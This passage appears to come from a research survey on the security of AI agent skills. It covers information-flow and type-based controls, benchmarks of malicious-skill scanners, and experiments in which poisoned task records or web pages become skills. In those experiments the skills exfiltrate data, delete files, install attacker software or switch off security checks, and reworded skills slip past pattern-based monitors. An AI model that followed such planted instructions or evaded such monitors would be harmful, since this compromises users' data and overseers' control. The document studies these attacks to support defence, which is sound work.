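Some of this checking can happen before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in their static tool. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

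*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) notes that CaMeL's protection requires the model to write the program before reading any data. With Hermes Agent's /learn command, the agent fetches the page first and then writes the skill. If CaMeL's privileged model read the quickstart page, the interpreter would mark `SERVER` as trusted, regardless of who chose its value. The page could also influence the program's steps, including whether it checks signatures. An attacker could therefore help design the program, and the interpreter would still track values through it accurately.

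Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, supply a rule for this case. Their calculus is a small programming language for agents in which each conversation with a model has a combined label, as in FIDES. Any code the model writes runs under that label. If the conversation has label L, then for every value V that the code computes:

L ⊑ label(V)

V's label is therefore at least as restrictive as L, so the whole-file label carries over to everything the script produces. If the conversation included the quickstart page, every result of the script is tainted by that page.

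The researchers also proved a *noninterference* theorem and checked the proof in Lean. Roughly, however an attacker changes the untrusted inputs, the results labelled trusted will occur with the same probabilities. The only exception is that untrusted input may affect whether a run finishes. The theorem covers agents that generate and run code, for which CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can lose track of influence when a program skips a branch, the implicit flow Denning described in the 1970s.

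The approach can work in practice. An agent written in the calculus resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off.

The theorem implies that when a skill is written from an untrusted page, none of its script's results are trusted. Using them for anything important requires an endorsement, which is an explicit operation in the calculus that an auditor can find in the program. An endorsement can raise trust in a value without loosening the rules on secrecy, so approving the server address would not make the token public.

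### Types that limit what code can do

Another approach is to let the agent write any code, but run only code that passes a strict type check. Types distinguish kinds of data, such as numbers and text, and in some languages they also record which effects a piece of code may have, such as writing a file or using the network.

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA on this principle in Haskell. One of their examples is an agent that builds bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns it with the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. The agent's code has no other way to create a trusted entry, so a program that tries to write an invented citation does not compile. In 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had wrong authors, years or identifiers. An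 ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

A developer could protect the invoices in the same way by giving the agent these functions:

```haskell
download :: InvoiceNumber -> InvoiceIO (Pdf, Signature)
verify   :: Pdf -> Signature -> InvoiceIO VerifiedPdf
save     :: InvoiceNumber -> VerifiedPdf -> InvoiceIO ()
```

Each line lists a function's inputs, then its result. `InvoiceIO` marks code that may perform only these operations. `save` requires a `VerifiedPdf`, and only `verify` can produce one, so a script that skipped the signature check would not compile. The server address would be set inside `download`, where the script could not change it. The script could still save a genuine invoice under the wrong number.

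The protection depends on who writes the three functions. A developer who knows about the signatures can build the requirement in. If the agent wrote the functions from the quickstart page, they would probably have the same omission as the script.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this method extends a language's existing guarantees to programs that call an agent. If the language guarantees some property for every program that passes its type check, the property also holds for programs that call an agent, provided that all the code the agent generates passes the check before it runs. The proof replaces each call to the agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the code it returns and runs it. The theorem adds no new guarantees, so it does not rule out mistakes in the developer's functions.

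ELBA can also track information flow, using the existing Haskell library LIO. A running computation has a current label that reflects everything it has read so far. Reading less trusted data lowers the computation's integrity, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. LIO checks this label at run time and blocks writes that the label does not permit.

To test the worst case, the researchers made any sub-agent that read an injected instruction obey it. ELBA stopped all 735 attacks for each of four models with the policies on, compared with between 425 and 621 with them off. But the policies also blocked legitimate work. The agents completed 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with the policies on, compared with 494 to 558 without them.

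Odersky and colleagues use *capture checking*, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 language, to list the capabilities each function can use. In their notation, a function that takes an invoice number and downloads a file over the network might have the type `Int ->{net} Pdf`. A function that only turns the number into a file name has the type `Int -> String`, which lists no capabilities, so the compiler rejects the function if its code contacts a server.

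The TACIT system compiles each piece of code an agent submits before running it. The code can request access to named servers or to one folder, and the compiler ensures that it cannot keep that access after the block that requested it ends. A wrapper called `Classified` seals secret data. The agent's code can transform sealed data only with functions that have no capabilities, and the result stays sealed. For the invoice script, the developer would have to supply a function that attaches the sealed token only to requests for the billing server.

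TACIT is more precise than a sandbox around a whole process. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a private file and call a cloud model. A sandbox that permits both actions cannot stop the agent from sending the file to the model, but TACIT can block that flow.

TACIT suits skills written from untrusted documentation because it treats all of the agent's code as hostile. It trusts only the compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the compiled code and, optionally, a local model for secret data. It also bans language features that could bypass type checking, such as unchecked conversions between types.

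The researchers tested two models on 131 trials each, with injected instructions or users who asked for secrets directly. No secret appeared in the output when the data was sealed. Without the seal, one model leaked secrets in 2 trials and the other in 11. Writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls did little harm to the agents' performance. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service, and the one model tested on software repairs fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

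TACIT does not try to prevent wrong results, and its guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or the behaviour of outside programs that a script starts. It also requires Scala code, and Odersky and colleagues call Scala the only production-ready language with this kind of tracking. *LACUNA* (2026), which also applies capture checking to agent-written code, argues that its design would work in other statically typed languages that track effects or capabilities. Standard Python tracks neither, so export_invoices.py would need to be translated.

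### SkillFortify compares code with its manifest

SkillFortify works on skills in the formats that people already publish. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, defines a capability as a pair (r, ℓ). The resource r is one of eight types, including the file system, the network and the shell. The access level ℓ is one of four:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

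A skill's *declared* capabilities, Cap_D, are the ones listed in its manifest. The *required* capability of an action is the lowest level that permits it, such as (filesystem, READ) for reading a file. SkillFortify estimates what the whole skill requires by extracting its commands, web addresses, references to environment variables and blocks of code. A web address, for example, implies at least (network, READ). The result is the set of inferred capabilities, Cap_I, and the skill passes if, for every resource r:

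Cap_I(r) ⊑ Cap_D(r)

The confinement theorem then guarantees that no operation in the skill's code needs more than the manifest declares. The proof covers single operations first, then sequences, branches and loops, which add no capabilities beyond those of their parts.

The guarantee assumes that SkillFortify finds every operation and assigns each one a level at least as high as it needs. Bhardwaj states that the theorem covers only operations that the tool extracts. It does not cover commands that a script assembles from fragments at run time, or the effect of prose instructions on a model. A second theorem describes what a sandbox enforcing the manifest would guarantee, but Bhardwaj has not built that sandbox.

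The definitions are also too coarse to stop the theft of the token in export_invoices.py. The script makes ordinary read requests and saves files, so a manifest with (network, READ) and (filesystem, WRITE) should be enough. Neither capability identifies a server, so if the quickstart page supplied an attacker's address, the script would still pass with the same manifest, even though a "read" request would send the token to the attacker. Preventing this requires a capability for one named host.

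Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the 270 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 96.15%. This score measures how well the tool recognises attacks and is separate from the confinement theorem. The absence of false alarms may be partly due to the test set, because the generator made the harmless skills without any suspicious patterns, while real skills often start other programs and use the network for good reasons.

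Most of SkillFortify's detections came from matching known patterns. The tool also has a rule called information-flow analysis, which looks for encoded data combined with access to an outside server. This rule fired 44 times on the malicious skills but caught none that the patterns had missed. It does not follow individual values from source to sink, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of analysis applied to export_invoices.py above.

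SkillFortify missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one. Detecting these requires a list of the company's packages, which the skill does not contain. SkillFortify can at least record a cryptographic hash of each installed skill, so that later changes to its contents can be detected.

### How fine a label can be

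These methods support labels of different precision for different properties:

| Property | Finest label | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Where run-time data comes from and which operations it reaches | Each value | The analyser covers all the code, including libraries |
| What the code is able to affect | Each function, in a language that tracks capabilities; otherwise the whole script | A correct compiler and library, or a sandbox |
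| Which documents may have influenced the code | The whole file | A complete record of what the model had read |
| Whether the code performs a required check | Each rule that somebody has written | Somebody knows that the check is necessary |

Code can therefore have a more exact label than a note, but only about what the code does with data and permissions. The origin label of export_invoices.py still covers the whole file. If the user confirms the billing server's address, the system can endorse that one value and let the script send the token there, but the other lines remain tainted.

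The value and function labels also apply only to the exact code the analyser examined. If /learn later merges a second page into the skill, the system has to update the origin label and repeat the analysis. An edit that leaves the approved address unchanged could still add a request that sends the token elsewhere.

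## Benchmarks: how well scanners tell harmful skills from harmless ones

Program analysis checks a skill against hand-written rules. Sites that distribute thousands of skills need a faster method, so they run scanners that read a whole skill and return a verdict such as "do not install". Some scanners match known patterns, some trace data through the code, and some use a language model to judge the skill.

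Researchers test scanners on skills they have already sorted into harmful and harmless. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful skills that a scanner flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless skills that it flags. A scanner that flagged every skill would have a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate, so readers need both rates to judge a scanner.

### Scanning without a language model

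In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that uses only static analysis. It searches for dangerous keywords and odd statistical patterns, traces data from sources to sinks, looks for unusual combinations of libraries, and compares a skill's declared purpose with its code. It combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100 and flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

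The researchers created 266 harmful samples covering 16 types of attack, 199 of them by inserting an attack into a real skill. They treated 2,000 skills from a public collection as harmless. The scanner detected 62.4% of the harmful samples, and its published precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.8%. In cross-validation, the detection rate was almost the same, but the implied false-alarm rate was about 1%.

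The scanner's detection rate varied widely by type of attack. It caught 93% of the skills that sent private data to an outside server, but only 5 of the 12 that had malicious instructions in prose, and those five also contained code. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed files on the user's machine. Deleting a project takes the same command as clearing a temporary folder, so the code alone did not look unusual. Eleven samples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A scanner that caught 24% of such attacks on average would still miss all 11 about one time in twenty.

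### Labels confirmed by running the skill

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) checked whether inserted attacks worked by having an agent use each generated skill in a sandbox while monitoring software recorded file access, processes and network connections. They kept a skill if the recording matched the intended harm, or if a second model judged with at least 70% confidence that the attack had taken effect. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The benchmark also includes 703 harmful skills from public registries, which two researchers checked by hand, and 27 from scanners' own test suites.

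This method labels code more reliably than prose. Harmful code leaves a record of what it did, but an instruction that only changes the agent's answer does not, so its label depends on the second model's judgement. That model also counted a sample as confirmed if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it. However, two human reviewers agreed with the labels on all 300 generated skills they checked.

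The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. Guo and colleagues treated them as harmless because they had passed ClawHub's screening. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, flagged only four of them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's screening already includes VirusTotal, so this result probably makes VirusTotal look better than it is.

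VirusTotal detected 21.6% of the harmful skills overall but 87.9% of the 703 that came from registries. Of those 703, 609 delivered malware, mostly by the same method, and two accounts had published 81% of the set. A benchmark made only of real cases would mainly have measured how well each scanner recognised a few campaigns.

### Code compared with prose

Guo and colleagues also separated attacks in code from attacks in written instructions:

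| Scanner | Code attacks detected | Prose attacks detected | False alarms, all harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, model | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules and model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

All four scanners detected a higher share of code attacks than prose attacks. In Guo and colleagues' breakdown, Sentry's detection rate is only about two points lower on prose, although they write in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on prose attacks. The gap is much wider for the other three. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-assisted scanner did worst on instructions to slant the agent's answers, detecting only about a third of them.

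*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in rules. In one of its seven test sets, the attacks are written mainly in natural language. Cisco's rules detected 7.5% of the harmful skills in that set, and the rules in SkillSpector, Nvidia's scanner, detected 11.8%. Adding a model raised the rates to 96.8% and 64.5%.

These results support part of the case for labelling code more finely than prose, because code gives a scanner more evidence. But the scanners return one verdict for a whole skill, so their scores do not show whether a label on a single value or function is correct. The false-alarm rates also combine code and prose, so scanners may catch harmful code more often partly because they also flag more harmless code.

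### Analysing instructions and code together

An analyst can detect some attacks only by reading a skill's instructions and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill whose instructions tell the agent to back up the finished file with a bundled script, which sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many harmless scripts upload files.

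MalSkills, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a password or contacting a server, from all of a skill's files. It links operations that handle the same data and uses fixed patterns and a language model to classify the linked operations as an attack or not. The researchers tested it on 100 harmful skills from publicly reported incidents and 100 popular harmless ones. It detected 92% of the harmful skills, with 5% false alarms. Most of the skills it missed involved misleading documentation, such as guidance that sent users to an outside download.

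They then tested the system with parts removed. Without the parsing rules that find operations in code, detection fell to 27%. Without the model's final judgement, false alarms rose to 49%. Removing the fixed attack patterns changed neither rate. Parsing could identify what a skill did, but the system needed a model to judge whether the skill's purpose justified it.

Zhao and colleagues apply program analysis to the prose itself. In their scanner, SCS, a model translates each instruction into a small set of operations. An instruction to read a key file and upload it would become two lines:

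```python
v0 = read_file("key_file")
http_post("https://server.example", v0)
```

SCS combines these lines with the skill's scripts in one graph. Each value has a trust level t (a higher number means less trusted), a sensitivity level s, and a set c of the kinds of operation that produced it. When two values contribute to a third, SCS combines their labels:

(t₁, s₁, c₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂, c₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂)

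This applies Denning's rule to three properties at once. Fixed rules then trigger an alarm when, for example, a sensitive value reaches a network request.

SCS therefore labels each value in prose instructions, as program analysis does for code. Its labels are less reliable than those from program analysis because they depend on the translation. Across five models, SCS correctly translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 sampled instruction steps. If it translated 94% of steps correctly and errors were independent, it would get every step of a ten-step skill right about 54% of the time. The agent that later reads the skill may also interpret a step differently from the translation.

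Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 harmful and 117 harmless skills, all checked by hand. Averaged over the five models, SCS detected 95.2% of the harmful skills and raised false alarms on about 24% of the harmless ones. On the same skills, MalSkills detected 93.7% but raised false alarms on about 60%. Its false-alarm rate was 5% in its developers' own test, which used different models and many different skills. SkillFortify flagged about 68% of the harmless skills, although it had raised no false alarms on its own generated test set.

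### Why results differ between tests

How well Cisco's scanner performs depends heavily on the setting. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, ran it on MalSkillBench with a small model suited to local use. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports another small-model test, which included 60 harmless skills.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Language model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
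| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Ou and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 90.7% | 46.0% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Qwen3-8B | 85% | 67% |

The detection rate varies by 10 points and the false-alarm rate by almost 50. Guo and Ou used the same benchmark, so the difference between their results probably comes mainly from the model.

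Raising a scanner's alarm threshold makes it miss more harmful files. In *SkillGate* (2026), a scanner that combined rules with a model flagged only 0.73% of 1,500 harmless files at a very high threshold, but it detected only 18% of the harmful ones.

A scanner can also learn features specific to the collections it was trained on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, merged skills from public collections and trained simple classifiers on their wording. Their best classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections. When tested on skills from other collections, it still detected 95.6% of the harmful ones but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

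Yang and colleagues examined individual errors that six scanners made on 886 harmful and 591 harmless skills. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of the findings they analysed, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. Nearly half of that group involved normal use of a service, such as a phone-call skill sending its API key to the company that had issued it. An honest version of export_invoices.py does the same with the user's token. In about three-quarters of the attacks that the model-based scanners missed, the scanner had detected the harmful content but had rated it too low to block the skill or had classified it as harmless.

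### What a "safe" verdict is worth

A user who sees a skill marked safe wants to know how likely it is to be harmful anyway. That depends on the share of harmful skills p, as well as on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

P(harmful | marked safe) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The scanner with the best overall score in Yang and colleagues' test, skill-vetter with the Qwen3.6 model, had a detection rate of 93.0% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3%. Suppose it examines 10,000 skills and 1% of them are harmful:

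| | Marked safe | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful skills | 7 | 93 |
| 9,900 harmless skills | 9,276 | 624 |

Of the 9,283 skills marked safe, 7 are harmful, or about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 100 of all the skills scanned. If 20% of all the skills were harmful instead of 1%, about 1 in 55 of those marked safe would be harmful.

The flags are less informative. Only 93 of the 717 flagged skills are harmful, about 13%, because harmless skills are so much more common. Registry scans show the same effect. Of the skills MalSkills flagged on its balanced benchmark, 95% were harmful. When its developers scanned 150,108 skills from public registries, they confirmed 400 of 620 flags, or 65%. For SCS, the share fell from 80% on the benchmark to 25% in a scan of ClawHub.

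A single detection rate also hides the difference between code attacks and prose attacks. If 1% of skills contained a code attack, AI-Infra-Guard's rates from MalSkillBench imply that about 1 in 10,000 of the skills it marked safe would still contain one, compared with about 1 in 330 if 1% contained a prose attack. A "safe" verdict is therefore much stronger evidence against harmful code than against harmful instructions, assuming the false-alarm rate is the same for both.

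### Skills that nobody meant to be harmful

These calculations apply to skills like those in the benchmarks, most of which someone wrote or altered to do harm. Zhao et al. and Ou et al. both assume an attacker who publishes a skill for others to install. An agent that writes export_invoices.py from a bad quickstart page does not intend harm, and its script may be ordinary code except for one wrong address or one missing check.

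Yang and colleagues' labelling excludes many such skills. They sorted skills from public registries by intent and harm, and called a skill "risky" if it had a legitimate purpose but could cause damage. They left risky skills out of the test because the scanners have no separate category for them. The invoice script without its signature check fits this definition. If a reviewer overlooked the missing check, the script would be labelled harmless, and a scanner's correct report of the problem would count as a false alarm. This labelling makes sense in a test for malicious authors, but it can give a scanner a higher score for ignoring the kind of fault that careless documentation produces.

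A script poisoned with a false server address differs from the harmless version only in that address. A rule against sending secrets over the network would therefore flag both scripts, and a scanner that accepted normal logins could pass both.

The benchmarks give no detection rate for either fault. If 5% of the skills an agent writes from documentation lack a necessary check, and a scanner flags them at the same rate as sound ones, then d equals f and 5% of the skills marked safe still lack the check. Measuring the real rate would require controlled experiments in which the same agent writes skills from accurate and from altered pages.

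## Controlled experiments: what happens to untrusted content when it becomes a skill

The experiments closest to a comparison of accurate and altered pages use task records rather than documentation. Task records are logs of what a user asked for and what an agent did, and several systems turn them into skills so that the agent improves with practice. In two large experiments that appeared in August 2026, researchers planted harmful records among the inputs, let each system form skills as usual, and examined the results.

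### Detection before and after skill formation

For *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) prepared 150 task records. Of these, 65 contained a disguised harmful action, 65 were openly malicious counterparts, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions were sending out private data, gaining extra access, transferring money without permission, and leaving a hidden route for later misuse.

The researchers gave the same records to two systems. SkillX splits a record into small skills, each with a name, a description and code. Anything2Skill turns documents into the skill contracts described earlier, and in document mode it takes a whole record as one document. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, formed the skills and, as the judge, classified records and skills as malicious or benign.

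| System and type of record | Records that produced a skill | Records the judge flagged | Resulting skills the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX, disguised | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| SkillX, openly malicious | 100% | not reported | 27.0% |
| Anything2Skill, disguised | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, openly malicious | 0% | 100% | no skills |

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% overstates the loss, because SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 disguised records, and some of these skills contain only a harmless step, such as retrieving a list of songs. The larger count alone lowered the detection rate of a fixed list of suspicious patterns, which the researchers also tried. The list flagged 29 records and 29 skills, so its rate fell from 44.6% to 11.0%.

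The judge's percentages correspond to 64 flagged records and 30 flagged skills. If each skill came from a single record, at most 30 of the 65 records led to a flagged skill. Counted by record, detection therefore fell from 98.5% to 46% or less, which is still a large drop.

The Anything2Skill result is easier to interpret because the system made roughly one skill per record. Its document mode produced skills from 27 disguised records. The judge had flagged all 27 records, but it flagged only 12 of the resulting skills. The system made no skills from the other 38 disguised records or from any of the openly malicious ones, so it also filtered its input. Overall, 15 of the 65 disguised records (23%) led to a skill that passed the judge. SkillX had no comparable filter and made 241 skills from the openly malicious records, 73% of which passed.

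Anything2Skill also has a conversation mode that takes evidence from the user's messages but not the agent's. In that mode, only 7 of the 65 disguised records produced a skill. Narrowing what counts as evidence can keep harmful material out, though it would not help if the attacker were the user.

These figures come from one model, and a judge from another model family might have detected more. The comparison also omits the false-alarm rate for the 20 clean records, so part of the 98.5% could reflect a tendency to flag records in general. Even so, a "benign" verdict on a skill is weak evidence that its source was benign. In Anything2Skill's document mode, checking the records would have stopped all 15 cases that checking the skills missed.

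### Names and descriptions

The model that forms a skill also writes its name and description, so a harmful record can influence both the code and the text that explains it. Ying and colleagues tested how this text affected the judge, using 30 skills from each system. The judge flagged 11 of the SkillX skills when it saw only their content, but 3 when it also saw their names and descriptions. For Anything2Skill, the number fell from 14 to 8.

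The Anything2Skill figures also show that the judge is inconsistent. It flagged 26.7% of the complete skills in this test but 44.4% in the main test, which used much the same skills, so a difference of a few skills is weak evidence of a real effect.

Nineteen of the 30 SkillX skills also passed when a scanner examined only their code, without the accompanying text. Removing the description also removes the skill's stated purpose, but a reviewer could take the purpose from the user's request instead. For export_invoices.py, that request is to download invoices, and it does not depend on anything in the quickstart page.

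### Three records in a batch of thirty

SkillJack supplied harmful records directly, with few clean ones around them. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who contributes a small share of a common pool. The main target was SkillClaw, which collects sessions from many users. A model compares the sessions with an existing skill, decides whether to revise it, create a new one or do nothing, and sends the result to every user. In the attack, called PoisonedEvolution, the attacker can read the published skill and contribute sessions like any other user, but cannot see other people's sessions or edit the skill.

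Each trial used 30 task records about spreadsheets, three of them from the attacker. The researchers tested four target behaviours on six models, with 25 trials for each combination. They then tried the same behaviours on Trace2Skill, which differs in using separate models to analyse successful and failed tasks and then merging their findings in several stages.

| Behaviour written into the skill | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
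|---|---|---|
| Send sensitive data to an outsider | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Delete source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Install software from an attacker's registry | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switch off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All trials | 546 of 600 (91.0%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

A trial counted as a success if a fixed rule found new text in the skill that described the behaviour. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for servers, files and settings, and no agent carried out the instructions, so the figures measure what the systems wrote down, not damage.

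Switching off security checks was the most successful behaviour on SkillClaw and the least successful on Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the Trace2Skill model that analyses failures, which tries to identify missing abilities that would explain why a task failed. Relaxing a safety rule seldom looks like a missing ability. A filter designed around the behaviours that succeed on one system could miss the main danger on another.

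The results also varied by model. On SkillClaw, GPT-5.4 wrote the target behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models each did so in all 100. Of the target behaviours, GPT-5.4 adopted the change of software registry least often, in 7 of 25 trials. In a separate test where four models wrote a new skill instead of revising an existing one, the target behaviour appeared in 490 of 600 trials.

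SkillClaw has two optional checks, one on the quality of sessions and one on a skill before publication, but the researchers left both off. Neither checks whether a source deserves trust, but either might have stopped some of the attacks for other reasons.

### Repetition matters more than share

The researchers then varied the number of attacker records and the size of the batch:

| Attacker records | Batch size | Attacker's share | Trials with the target behaviour |
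|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

One record in 30 and three in 100 are almost the same share, but the first succeeded 20% of the time and the second 88%. These systems look for patterns that recur across tasks, and three records that agree form a pattern even in a large pool. Limiting each contributor to 3% of the evidence would therefore give little protection.

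A skill written from documentation lacks even the weak protection seen here against a single record. For example, Hermes Agent's /learn command can write a skill from one web page without requiring confirmation from a second page.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial of a defence. Before a pattern could enter a skill, it needed support from at least three users and three separate groups of records. No single source could supply most of the support, and records with very similar text counted for less. The defence blocked all 25 attempts in which the attacker's records came from one group. It accepted the only clean example tested, which had five varied sessions.

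One clean example is too few to show how often the check would reject honest skills. The researchers also assumed that the system already knew which records belonged together, and they note that an attacker with several accounts could imitate independent users. Counting sources works better for habits that many users share than for facts that only one company can supply. A billing service usually has one official set of instructions, so the check would reject export_invoices.py whether the quickstart page was honest or forged.

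### Do the attacks work elsewhere?

A later test suggests these success rates depend heavily on the set-up. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tried both attacks on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, which forms skills from conversations. Of 36 runs, 24 ended in rejection, 9 produced a skill with only part of the target behaviour, and 3 produced the complete behaviour. All three came from SkillJack's method on Trace2Skill. PoisonedEvolution achieved none, although Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate for it on Trace2Skill.

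The same researchers obtained very different figures in their main test, which measured attack success on later tasks. When the task was to recognise paraphrases, PoisonedEvolution succeeded 93.6% of the time on Trace2Skill and 13.4% on AutoSkill. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they had less reason to make the older ones perform well. They also used different tasks and a different model. Their results are a reason not to treat 91% as a general rate, but they do not show that skill formation reliably removes harmful content, since both attacks still succeeded in some settings.

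### Unsafe tools without an attacker

An agent can also create an unsafe skill when nobody has planted anything malicious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each pair built around a different type of software vulnerability. The first task was an ordinary request, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, for which the agent could write and store a tool. The second was a similar request where a careless tool could do damage, for instance because the archive contained file names that led outside the folder. The `int()` conversion in export_invoices.py guards against the same kind of fault.

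A judge model found the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases across eight models, with rates for individual models ranging from 56% to 76%. In 34.5% of all cases, the stored tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check in a step before or after it.

Even a perfect inspection of the stored code would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. An accurate label for the code does not indicate whether an agent will use it properly in a later task. But the study did not compare reusing a tool with writing a new one for the second task, so it cannot show that storing the tool made the agents less safe. They might have made the same mistakes with a new tool.

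Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would notice malicious code in outside software before turning it into a tool. They added harmful code to eight popular projects, creating 371 samples. The six models tested refused between 0.3% and 7.3% of them. When the best model was explicitly told to assess safety first, its refusal rate rose to 69.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers suggested scanning each new tool and having a model check it again on reuse, but they did not test either measure.

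### Selecting a skill and acting on it

A harmful sentence in a stored skill takes effect only when an agent selects the skill and follows it. Ying and colleagues tested the selection step. They filled a SkillX library with 305 poisoned skills and 51 clean ones, then gave the system 32 attack-related tasks and 15 unrelated ones. They recorded a "trigger" in 18 of the 32 attack-related tasks (56.2%) and 3 of the 15 unrelated ones. With Anything2Skill, the rate on attack-related tasks was 89.2%, but all 30 skills in that library came from poisoned records, so the system had no clean skills to choose.

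A trigger meant that the system selected a skill that the judge and the pattern list together classed as a violation, whether or not the skill ran. A skill that escaped both could not count as a trigger, which makes the detection and trigger rates hard to combine. The 56.2% figure therefore does not measure how often a skill was both well hidden and effective.

In a very small follow-up, the researchers had the model write code with poisoned skills in its prompt. The code contained a dangerous call in 3 of 4 attack tasks and in neither of 2 clean tasks. The researchers did not run the code against any live service.

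In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour. They attacked the skill-forming process of three agents, including Voyager, which stores its skills as code, and then asked innocent-looking questions related to the stored skills. The share of replies that a judge classed as harmful rose from 5.5% to 32.5% for Voyager and from 6.5% to 19.2% for AutoSkill. The third agent, ExpeL, also gave more harmful replies, but its refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%, so a poisoned library can make an agent less useful as well as less safe.

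The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and the judge assessed their written replies, not the effects of running code. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' behaviour on benchmark tasks and found that skills formed from poisoned input could change that behaviour while ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same. None of these experiments measured stolen data, lost money or other harm in live use.

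### A small trial of review and monitoring

Ying and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack. In the *review*, a model examined each skill before it entered the library and blocked those it flagged. The *monitor* compared the agent's actions with a list of risky patterns and blocked any that matched.

| Defence | SkillX, triggers in 15 tasks | Anything2Skill, triggers in 20 tasks |
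|---|---|---|
| Review only | 1 | not reported |
| Monitor with the original 16 patterns | 0 | 17 |
| Monitor with 54 patterns | not tested | 4 |
| Review and monitor together | 2 | 1, using 54 patterns |

The review blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned SkillX skills, yet only one trigger remained in 15 tasks. How the researchers counted triggers may explain much of this low number. The review removed skills that a model had flagged, and a skill counted as a trigger only if the judge and pattern list classed it as a violation. Poisoned skills missed by both checks could stay in the library without affecting the count.

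The monitor let no triggers through in 15 tasks, but this result is also uncertain. A monitor that lets through 18% of triggers would do the same about one time in twenty. The researchers did not measure how often the monitor blocked legitimate actions.

On SkillX, using both defences gave two triggers, while the monitor alone gave none. The researchers suggest that the review changed which skills remained available, so the agent chose different ones whose actions matched none of the monitor's patterns. This is plausible, but a difference of two tasks in 15 could easily be chance.

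The Anything2Skill result is more informative. The original patterns missed 17 of 20 cases because skill formation had reworded the same actions. The researchers added 38 patterns after studying these failures, so the improvement to four triggers does not predict how well the new list would work on new cases. Like the judge, a list of phrases depends on how a model words the skill.

### Deleting the source does not delete the skill

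Ying and colleagues tested whether deleting a malicious source stops an attack after an agent has made skills from it. They ran the same 25 attack-related tasks in three conditions. With the poisoned records in the model's context and no skills, 17 tasks (68%) triggered the attack. With skills made from the records, 10 tasks (40%) triggered it. After the researchers deleted the records but left the skill library unchanged, 8 tasks (32%) still triggered it.

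The researchers call this 80% persistence. The drop from 10 to 8 is probably ordinary variation between runs, because deleting the records did not change the skill library. The direct attack triggered more often, but deleting its records would have ended it.
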